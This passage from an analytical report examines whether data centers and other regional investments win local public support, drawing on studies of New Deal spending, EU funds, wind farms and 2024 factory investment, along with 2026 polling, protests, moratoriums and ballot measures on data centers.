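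A proper test would apply the method Bahar and Wright used for counties, comparing Quincy with a weighted mixture of other irrigated farm towns in eastern Washington, such as Othello. All of them faced the same minimum wage, potato prices and recession. If poverty fell about as far in those towns, then Quincy's data centers gave it a very good high school and lower taxes, which are worth having, but did not cause its fall in poverty.

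## Studies of whether regional investment wins votes

A data center could win support for the people who brought it even if it does little for local employment. Governors hope for votes, and AI companies may hope that host communities will come to like them and their technology. Researchers have tested many times whether investment wins votes, by comparing places that received public money or a new facility with similar places that did not. They have rarely tested whether it improves opinions of the company or its technology, and gratitude to a politician is weak evidence of gratitude to either.

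### New Deal grants and European funds

The New Deal, President Roosevelt's relief and public works programs of the 1930s, offers good evidence that spending can change how people act toward their country. *New Deal, New Patriots* (Caprettini and Voth, 2022) measured each American county's support for the war effort in World War II through three acts that required sacrifice: volunteering for the Army, winning medals for heroism, and buying war bonds, which tied up savings for ten years.

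Counties that had received twice as much New Deal money per person bought 19 percent more war bonds, and had 8 percent more volunteers and 16 percent more medal winners. The average person bought $65 of bonds in 1944, so 19 percent is about $12 per person. The medal estimate is the least certain. Caprettini and Voth adjusted for volunteering and medals in the First World War, so long-standing differences in patriotism cannot explain the pattern.

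They also used two instruments for aid to farmers, drought and having the local member of Congress on the House Agriculture Committee. Areas with either one received more aid. Both predicted more patriotic acts after 1941, but droughts before 1933, when farmers got little help, did not.

Records for about 12 million men show that those who had worked for the Works Progress Administration, which gave jobs to the unemployed, were a third more likely to volunteer. Farmhands, who often lost work when the government paid farm owners to leave fields unplanted, volunteered less where farm aid was generous. So people seem to have reacted to what the programs did for them personally, not just to the total spent in their county. The effect was no larger in counties that had voted heavily for Roosevelt, which suggests that the money built loyalty to the country more than to the president.

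In Italy, European Union (EU) money seems to have reduced anger more than it won support. *Populist voting and losers' discontent* (Albanese, Barone and de Blasio, 2022) compared municipalities on either side of the border between regions that did and did not qualify for the EU's most generous funding. Municipalities on the better-funded side received about €125 more per resident each year. The study measured populism using experts' ratings of how authoritarian and how hostile to elites each party was, weighted by the party's local vote in the 2013 election. The better-funded side scored about 9 percent lower on this measure.

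An earlier draft by Albanese and colleagues put the drop at 5 percent. Hostility to elites accounted for all of it, and it made no difference whether the money went to public works, subsidies or the running costs of local government. Populist parties lost votes, but other parties did not gain any. A summary on VoxEU, an economics website, adds that turnout fell by 9 percentage points. Some discontented people may have stayed home, which helps mainstream parties but doesn't show that voters were grateful for the investment.

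A 9-point fall in turnout is large for €125 a year. The border also separates regional governments, which could have affected voting in other ways, although the municipalities on either side had similar income sources, education and earlier right-wing voting.

Wales offers a cleaner comparison, because officials drew the border between its two EU funding regions in 1998 and it has no political or administrative meaning. West Wales and the Valleys received about €2 billion from the EU in each seven-year budget period, compared with about €300 million for East Wales. Crescenzi, Di Cataldo and Giua (2020), in *It's not about the money. EU funds, local opportunities, and Euroscepticism*, compared voting districts on the two sides of the border in the 2016 Brexit referendum. The extra money made no difference on average to the share voting to remain in the EU.

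The funding did seem to matter where the local job market had improved. In the better-funded area, the Remain vote was about 1.8 points higher for each 1-point fall in unemployment between 2001 and 2011, compared with about 0.5 points in East Wales. This difference is only weakly significant. When Crescenzi and colleagues included all of Wales instead of only districts near the border, their preferred estimate was half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Districts where unemployment fell may also have changed in other ways, for instance by attracting younger commuters. The result is suggestive, but less firm than the finding that money alone had no effect.

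### Wind turbines

A wind farm resembles a data center more than a grant does, because residents have to live near it. In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, passed a law that offered wind developers long-term contracts and took away towns' power to refuse turbines. Companies then built where the wind was strongest, which has little to do with politics. Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, used this siting pattern to compare how precincts with and without turbines voted in the 2011 election.

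The Ontario Liberals' vote share fell by 4 to 10 percent in precincts with an existing or proposed turbine, and the effect reached about 3 km. Stokes estimates that the party lost about 6,050 votes because of turbines, mostly from people who switched parties. The number was small, but the Liberals fell one seat short of a majority, and the government responded by halting new wind projects. A 2010 poll had found that 90 percent of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region. Voters barely punished the federal Liberal Party, which had no say over the policy, so they seem to have known which government was responsible.

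Urpelainen and Zhang reached the opposite conclusion for the United States. In *Not in My Backyard?*, a Journal of Politics summary of their published paper, they estimate that each megawatt of wind power raised the Democratic vote in House elections by 0.03 percentage points, or 3 points per 100 MW. Incumbents as a group neither gained nor lost, but Democrats gained and Republicans lost, apparently because voters knew which party favored wind power.

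Urpelainen and Zhang's 2016 working paper, *Electoral Backlash or Positive Reinforcement?*, argues that both results can be true. Noise and spoiled views affect only people close to a turbine, while land payments and jobs spread across a much larger congressional district. But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because turbines also won votes in Minnesota precincts, which are as local as Ontario's. UConn Today's *Study* reports that adding at least one turbine to a Minnesota precinct raised the incumbent party's vote there by 1.8 to 9 points. Ontario's decision to overrule its towns may have caused much of the anger, and Stokes suggests involving residents earlier and sharing revenue with them.

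The American estimate also looks too large. In a district where 300,000 people vote, 3 points is 9,000 votes, or 180 per turbine for a wind farm of perhaps 50 turbines. Urpelainen and Zhang used each district's wind potential as an instrument and checked that windy districts were not changing in unrelated ways, but those districts could still have been moving toward Democrats for reasons the checks missed.

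### New factories and the 2024 election

The Biden administration's industrial policies amount to the largest recent test of whether factories win votes. They offered about $198 billion over ten years in tax credits for clean energy and clean-energy manufacturing, and separate subsidies for semiconductor plants. Counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2024 produce about 37 percent of national output but attracted over 73 percent of the private investment announced since 2021 in clean technology, semiconductors and other advanced manufacturing, according to Brookings' *The Bidenomics investment boom in red America*.

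The administration gained few votes from these investments. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compares counties that received private investment because of the clean-energy law with similar counties that did not. It finds no consistent reward or punishment for Democrats in races for president, Congress or governor. *Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, counts roads and other infrastructure as well as chip and clean-energy projects. Each project was associated with a gain of 0.028 percentage points for Kamala Harris relative to Biden in 2020. The median county had four projects, for a total gain of 0.11 points, or about 13 votes in a county where 12,000 people vote.

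Pike found no effect overall, but places under pressure from both globalization and the shift away from fossil fuels moved 2 to 3 points toward the Democrats after receiving investment. An effect that appears in only one subgroup may be chance. If it is real, it fits the Welsh result, because a new factory offers these places the kind of work they have been losing, which a data center would not.

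The weak response may be partly because many of the projects were still only plans in November 2024 and Biden was not on the ballot. Voters also may not have connected the factories with the federal government. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, surveyed 5,026 Americans in 2024 and calculated how far each lived from new projects. The closest fifth of respondents were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than the most distant fifth to have noticed a project. They were no more likely to say that Biden was responsible, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 7 points in his favor.

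Governors got more credit than Biden. In the same surveys, 49 percent of people held their governor at least partly responsible for the projects and 41 percent held Biden responsible, according to DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*. Gazmararian and colleagues also collected public statements about 327 factory projects. Governors commented on more of them than the White House did, and Republican governors never credited Biden. Companies, which have to get along with both parties, mostly thanked governors and local officials. The Center for American Progress earlier found that even workers at a heavily subsidized battery plant in Tennessee were largely unaware of the federal support.

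A governor can get credit for an investment even if the state's money did nothing to bring it about. Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Incentives to pander*, argue from voter surveys in the United States, Canada and Britain that tax breaks for companies are bad economic policy but politically useful, because they let politicians claim credit for investment. If only 12 percent of subsidized companies invest because of the subsidy, a governor who subsidizes 100 companies can still claim credit for all 100. This helps explain why states keep tax exemptions that lose money.

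Voters do care what they get, though. In an American survey experiment that varied the details of foreign investment projects, Jud found evidence that politicians lose support when they subsidize projects that voters think will do little for local living standards. A project that gets a $180 million sales tax waiver and creates 150 permanent jobs could easily look that way to voters who hear both numbers.

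### How data centers compare

These studies suggest that people are more likely to be grateful for an investment if many of them can see the benefits, they know who provided those benefits, living nearby has few drawbacks, and enough time has passed for the benefits to arrive. Data centers do poorly on most of these conditions, though a county can improve some of them.

The money could be large enough for residents to notice. The hypothetical county would collect about $470 per resident in property tax each year, roughly twice the extra EU funding in the Italian municipalities at today's prices. But if the county cuts its tax rate while house prices rise, as Loudoun did, homeowners never see the higher bill they would otherwise have received. They would notice a new school or a rebate check much more easily.

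Jobs will persuade fewer people. If the data center hires 30 unemployed residents in a county with a labor force of 12,000, the unemployment rate falls by 0.25 percentage points. At the rate found in West Wales, that would shift the vote by less than half a percentage point.

A data center's tax revenue has no single clear giver, since the company pays the tax, the county spends it, and the state may have waived a different tax to attract the company. The clean-energy surveys suggest that the governor will get most of the credit for the opening. The county board may get the blame, since it usually holds the hearings and approves the site. Urpelainen and Zhang ask whether higher-level politicians benefit from unpopular facilities while local politicians are hurt by them, and data centers seem likely to work this way. If the company hides behind a shell firm until late in the process, residents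 also have a reason to distrust it before they have received anything.

A wind farm's drawbacks are mostly local, and its benefits can spread more widely. A data center is nearly the reverse, because one county gets the property tax while a whole grid region may pay more for electricity. A data center might therefore win votes for a county official but lose them for a governor or a member of Congress. People living near a data center have the most to complain about. Eurich's *Renewables and Presidential Approval* found that approval of President Obama, who supported wind power, fell among Americans exposed to more turbine noise. That effect was temporary, but the effect of data center noise might last longer because cooling equipment runs in all weather.

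People showed their gratitude for the New Deal several years after the money reached them, and West Wales had received extra EU funds for 16 years before the Brexit referendum. A data center brings traffic and construction noise first and most of its tax revenue later. If the county waives the property tax for ten years, a governor who announces the project and serves two four-year terms will have left office before residents see the full benefit. Officials who want credit sooner could negotiate fixed payments that start when construction does.

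Even if a county handled all of this well, its residents might not come to like the company or AI more. None of these studies measured opinion of a company. Urpelainen and Zhang came closest to measuring opinion of a technology. Their survey data showed that wind farms did not change people's views on environmental issues in general, even as Democrats gained votes. Views on environmental issues are not quite the same as views on wind power, but the finding suggests that voters can reward the party that brings a benefit without adopting the rest of its outlook.

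There is less reason to expect a data center to change its neighbors' minds about AI. People who live near a wind farm can watch the technology work, while people who live near a data center see a large building with few windows. The AI inside is no more useful to them, and no less likely to threaten their jobs, than if they lived a thousand miles away.

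## Surveys, protests and elections over data centers

The share of Americans who opposed having a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in October, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026), conducted by the research firm PF Global. Backing data centers helped a candidate slightly in January but hurt one by October.

### What the polls ask

Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* is the newest poll, taken after the midterm elections. Of 1,045 likely voters surveyed between November 15 and 17, 57% would oppose a proposal to build a data center in their community and 35% would support it.

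Several earlier polls found more opposition. In Gallup's spring survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Opposition was about 65 percent in two August polls, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) and a University of Massachusetts survey that its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

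| Poll | Date in 2026 | Respondents | Where the data center would be | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, for Gallup | Published in May | Americans | In their local area | About 70%, including 48% strongly |
| University of Massachusetts, in Talking Points Memo | August | 1,000 adults | In their community | 65% |
| YouGov | August 28–31 | Americans | In their community | Nearly two thirds |
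| Politico | October | Americans | Within three miles of home | 50% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters | In their community | 57%, including 38% strongly |

Wording probably explains some of the differences. Gallup asked about an "AI data center", which may have drawn opposition from people who mainly object to AI. Politico's question placed the data center closest to respondents' homes, but Politico still found the least opposition, so the polls may also differ in how they treat people with no opinion. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few Americans knew much about data centers. The Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that many were still unsure in September.

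The polls contain less information about who people think will benefit. Most respondents to the CBS poll expected harm to the environment and local resources, though some saw economic benefits. In the YouGov poll, 51 percent called new data centers bad for the country and 20 percent called them good. Nearly two thirds opposed one in their own community, so at least roughly one in seven Americans objects to a local data center without thinking that data centers hurt the country. But most opponents do not seem to simply want the data center built somewhere else.

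Americans in both parties worry more about AI's effect on the environment than they did a year earlier, according to a poll by AP-NORC and a University of Chicago institute (PBS News, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026).

### Whether neighbors think differently

No published study seems to have tested whether living near a data center changes what people think of AI. The nearest evidence is about attitudes to data centers, and it conflicts. Yue and Zeng found that opposition is more common where data centers already operate. But Alex Hubbard, in a Berkeley Lab briefing for the Maine Data Center Advisory Council, reports "durably higher acceptance" in towns that have hosted them for years. Hubbard cites no study for this, so the claim is weaker, but both could be true.

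One reason is that data centers attract more data centers, so host counties get more new proposals for residents to fight. Suppose 100 counties have data centers and 100 have none, and developers propose new projects in 60 of the host counties and 10 of the others. If residents organize against a quarter of the proposals in host counties and half of those elsewhere, there will be 15 fights in host counties and 5 in the rest. Opposition is then three times as common in host counties, even though residents there are half as likely to fight any given project.

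Size also matters, since a town that got used to a 20 MW building may still fight a 1,000 MW campus. The briefing itself attributes most conflicts to construction next to homes and to generator noise.

A town may grow more content with a data center once construction traffic ends and tax revenue arrives. Acceptance may also rise without anyone changing their mind, because residents who can't stand the noise move away. If the evidence of acceptance predates 2026, it was collected before national opinion became more negative.

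Yue and Zeng add that they can't tell whether the pattern reflects a reaction to the local data center or a wider anxiety about AI. A good test would be to survey the same people before and after a data center opens, along with people near cancelled projects, and to ask about the data center and AI separately.

### Protests, moratoriums and cancelled projects

Opponents usually start with the local zoning board. Yue and Zeng cite a public database, the Data Center Tracker, that has logged more than 1,200 actions since early 2024, including zoning fights, campaigns and moratoriums, which stop a government from approving new projects for a set time.

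Some of these fights end in cancellation. Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, counted 46 AI projects in 20 states that were blocked, stalled or withdrawn because of local opposition between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. Their announced investment totaled between $137 billion and $172 billion. Six of the cancellations came in 2024 and 25 in 2025, which leaves 15 for the first four and a half months of 2026. (The study's summary gives more than 20 for 2026, which doesn't fit the total.) Virginia had 11 cancellations, Indiana seven and Texas five.

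Even if the count misses many cases, it is small compared with the more than 2,000 data centers developers have proposed nationwide. A typical proposal is more likely to fail for lack of power or money than because of protesters.

After the protests, lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills for temporary bans by May 2026, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, but the governor vetoed it. Governor Kathy Hochul then approved a one-year moratorium on new projects in New York, the first in any state.

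Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to impose a nationwide moratorium on new AI data centers, but it has not passed. A much milder bill, which would have asked states to consider acting to keep data centers from raising power bills, passed the House in September but failed in the Senate.

### The November 2026 elections

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and chose the more restrictive side in 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) describes Ohio as the epicenter of the movement against data centers.

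Several Ohio towns, including Granville and Urbana, approved outright bans on data centers. Others, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned only those that use more than 25 MW. The average American data center of 2010 to 2023 used 21 MW, which is under that limit, but those opening now average 100 MW. Voters in the towns with the 25 MW limit were rejecting AI campuses more than server buildings in general.

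Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters sided against data center development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney 2026). But citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so the votes mostly took place where opponents had already organized. The results are a poor guide to how a struggling town that has asked for a data center would vote.

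The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where people voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. In 2025 the city had rezoned 320 acres for a multibillion-dollar data center, which the measure would not have affected. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor, who opposed the measure, disputes that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers.

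Opponents of data centers also won major offices. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio from Republicans had all promised moratoriums, according to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates electric utilities for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers".

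The Texas pause alone could affect up to 88.4 GW of planned capacity, depending on how the state carries it out. Much of that capacity would probably never have opened anyway, and a new governor still has to turn the campaign promise into an order or a law.

#### How many votes data centers moved

It is much harder to show that opposition to data centers won these races for Democrats. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists other causes: high prices, the war in Iran, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. If nearly every Democrat opposes data centers in a year when Democrats win, that position will seem to have helped them even if it changed no votes.

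Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that data centers probably flipped few votes, although they gave Democrats plenty of material for attack ads. In competitive races, Politico counted 579 ads that mentioned data centers. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80 percent of them. Yet 46 percent of Americans did not know where their House candidate stood on the issue.

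Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI safety, has made the only attempt so far to measure the effect on voting across many counties. Its memo compares 1,540 counties in 16 states, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Counties with large data centers moved 2.2 points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same states. But host counties tend to be larger and faster-growing, so they may have swung for other reasons.

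A more careful comparison covers counties that Trump won by at least 20 points and where developers have only proposed a project. After adjusting for past voting, population, race and rural or urban status, the gap was 1.1 points. The memo describes this as an association, not proof of cause.

The memo also found that Republican votes fell 1.1 percent more in strongly Republican host counties than in similar counties, while Democratic votes did not change significantly. This suggests that some Republicans stayed home and few switched sides, much as in the Italian municipalities that received extra European money. In a county that Republicans would otherwise win by 10,000 votes to 4,000, a 1.1 percent loss of Republican votes would narrow the margin by about half a percentage point. An effect that small would change the outcome of very few races, and almost none in counties this lopsided.

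### Who is on each side

Supporters of data centers include technology companies, developers, business lobbies and President Trump. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on the midterms. Ruddock thinks the spending achieved little.

The opponents are an unusual political mix that includes Sanders, Humans First, environmental groups and conservative rural residents. Ohio's main campaign group, Conserve Ohio, is bipartisan. In the Massachusetts survey, majorities of Democrats (76 percent), independents (67 percent) and Republicans (52 percent) opposed a local data center.

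The public increasingly links data centers with the Republican Party, which puts its politicians in a harder position than Democrats. In Politico's October poll, 47 percent of people said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, compared with 36 percent for a Republican who did. Some Republicans have broken with Trump anyway. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a pause on construction but lost.

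People divide less clearly by class. Gutierrez found that the communities within three miles of the 46 cancelled projects were close to typical for the country, but slightly whiter and with modestly higher incomes. Almost none were poorer places with more residents of color.

Poorer communities may lack the lawyers and time to fight a zoning case, or they may want the investment more. Developers may also have proposed fewer projects there, since host neighborhoods have so far been richer than average. Gutierrez studied only projects that failed, so the data can't distinguish these explanations. If poorer communities lack the means to fight, struggling regions will end up with the data centers that other places refused, on worse terms.

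Rural opponents often object to data centers as unfair. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans heard there was no money for their schools while the state gave billions to data centers. "Data centers felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down," he said. Black organizers in Memphis and northern Florida similarly complain that companies put polluting facilities where residents have the least say. These arguments appeal even to people who have no opinion about AI.

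### Attempts to win consent

Companies increasingly offer host towns money directly. A host community agreement, or community benefits agreement, is a binding contract between a developer and a town. The terms Hubbard lists from existing agreements include community funds of $25 million to $143 million, limits on water use, help with bills, job training and money for fire services.

The agreement in Byron, New York, is worth about $25 million over 20 years, or more than $400 per resident each year. That is close to the $470 that the hypothetical county would collect in property tax. Larger places have settled for far less, so size does not determine what a town can get. A town still has to check what it gives up. If it waives $3 million of tax a year to receive $1.25 million, it loses $1.75 million a year.

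Trump has endorsed the idea, urging developers in October to pay communities a "dividend". He wrote that unpopular data centers "have become extremely popular when a financial deal is struck", but gave no evidence. A survey that Hubbard cites gives a little support to a weaker version of this claim. In it, 62 percent of residents said that community investment by the operator would improve their view, though they may feel differently once construction begins.

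Newton County, Georgia, is the main counterexample. Residents' wells ran dry after data center construction began there in 2018, and seven years later an offer of $50 million with a new campus failed to win them over. Hubbard concludes that lost trust is hard to recover. The size of the offer may also have mattered. It came to roughly $450 for each of the county's 112,000 or so residents (as of 2020), compared with more than $8,300 per resident in Byron over the life of its deal.

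Other promises concern bills and taxes. In March 2026 the Trump administration announced voluntary agreements in which technology companies promised to build power plants or otherwise supply their own electricity. Even if the companies keep their word, they will still compete with utilities for gas turbines and transformers, which can raise costs for everyone. A rate that regulators impose on large customers protects households better, because the companies have to pay it.

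Microsoft has said it will not ask local governments to cut its property taxes. The promise is valuable to host counties, but it doesn't cover state sales tax exemptions, which are worth more to companies in states such as Virginia.

#### The cost of secrecy

Developers often require officials to sign nondisclosure agreements about their projects. In a 2025 survey, 25 of 31 local officials in Virginia had signed one. Kassir (2026), in *A Question of Fit*, explains that companies want these agreements because data centers are complicated projects on tight schedules, and every question from residents adds delay and uncertainty. Secrecy also helps developers buy land for less, since landowners raise their prices when they learn that the buyer is a trillion-dollar company.

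Negotiating in secret can lose more time than it saves. In Arizona, Pima County's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell land for a $3.6 billion campus while a confidentiality agreement still kept the details secret. Tucson's city council then rejected the project 7 to 0. The county now requires 90 days' public notice before it votes on anything that officials negotiated in secret.

Gutierrez examined seven cancelled projects and found that opponents objected to hidden buyers and closed-door talks more consistently than to anything else. Opponents in national polls give different reasons. When the Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life. Perhaps most people dislike data centers for general reasons and get angry about secrecy only when a project is proposed in their own town.

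Microsoft stopped using nondisclosure agreements with local governments in March 2026, and at least ten states have bills to restrict such agreements. Openness removes one reason for neighbors who might have accepted a project to join the opposition, but it will not persuade people who object to the noise or the power demand.

### The case for refusing and the case for hosting

Industry's strongest argument is that a town can't lower its electric bills by rejecting a data center, because the company can build elsewhere on the same grid. This applies to the Ohio towns that voted for bans, whose grid also serves a dozen other states. Supporters can add that a data center may help the grid if regulators set the right conditions. For example, Kassir suggests that a large battery on the site could supply other customers when demand peaks.

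Business groups also warn against scaring investors away. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed a proposed statewide ban on data centers over 25 MW, though its energy director, Lindsey Short, conceded that public frustration "does not come out of nowhere".

The opponents' strongest argument is that a county has little left to bargain with once it has approved a project and the utility has agreed to serve it. Kassir sees moratoriums as a way to give communities time to decide what they want. Companies are so eager to get power quickly that an efficient route to a grid connection may be worth more to them than any tax break, which gives a county with spare capacity more leverage than its officials tend to assume.

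If the hypothetical county approves its data center now and waives half the property tax for ten years, it collects $70 million. If it waits a year, refuses the waiver and the company stays, it collects nine years of full tax over the same period, or $126 million. Waiting brings in more money on average unless the chance of the company leaving is above about 44 percent. A county with the only suitable substation for miles can take that risk, but one competing with ten similar sites probably can't.

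Opponents also point out that an old industrial site might attract something better than a data center. Kassir argues that a data center should be compared with the other uses a site could realistically support, rather than with permanent vacancy. This is persuasive near a growing city, but in a town whose mill has been empty for years, the other uses may be hypothetical, and opponents should have to name one.

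A nationwide moratorium would stop companies from getting around a local ban by building just across the county line, which still leaves everyone with higher bills. It would also override towns that want a data center, such as Jay, Maine.
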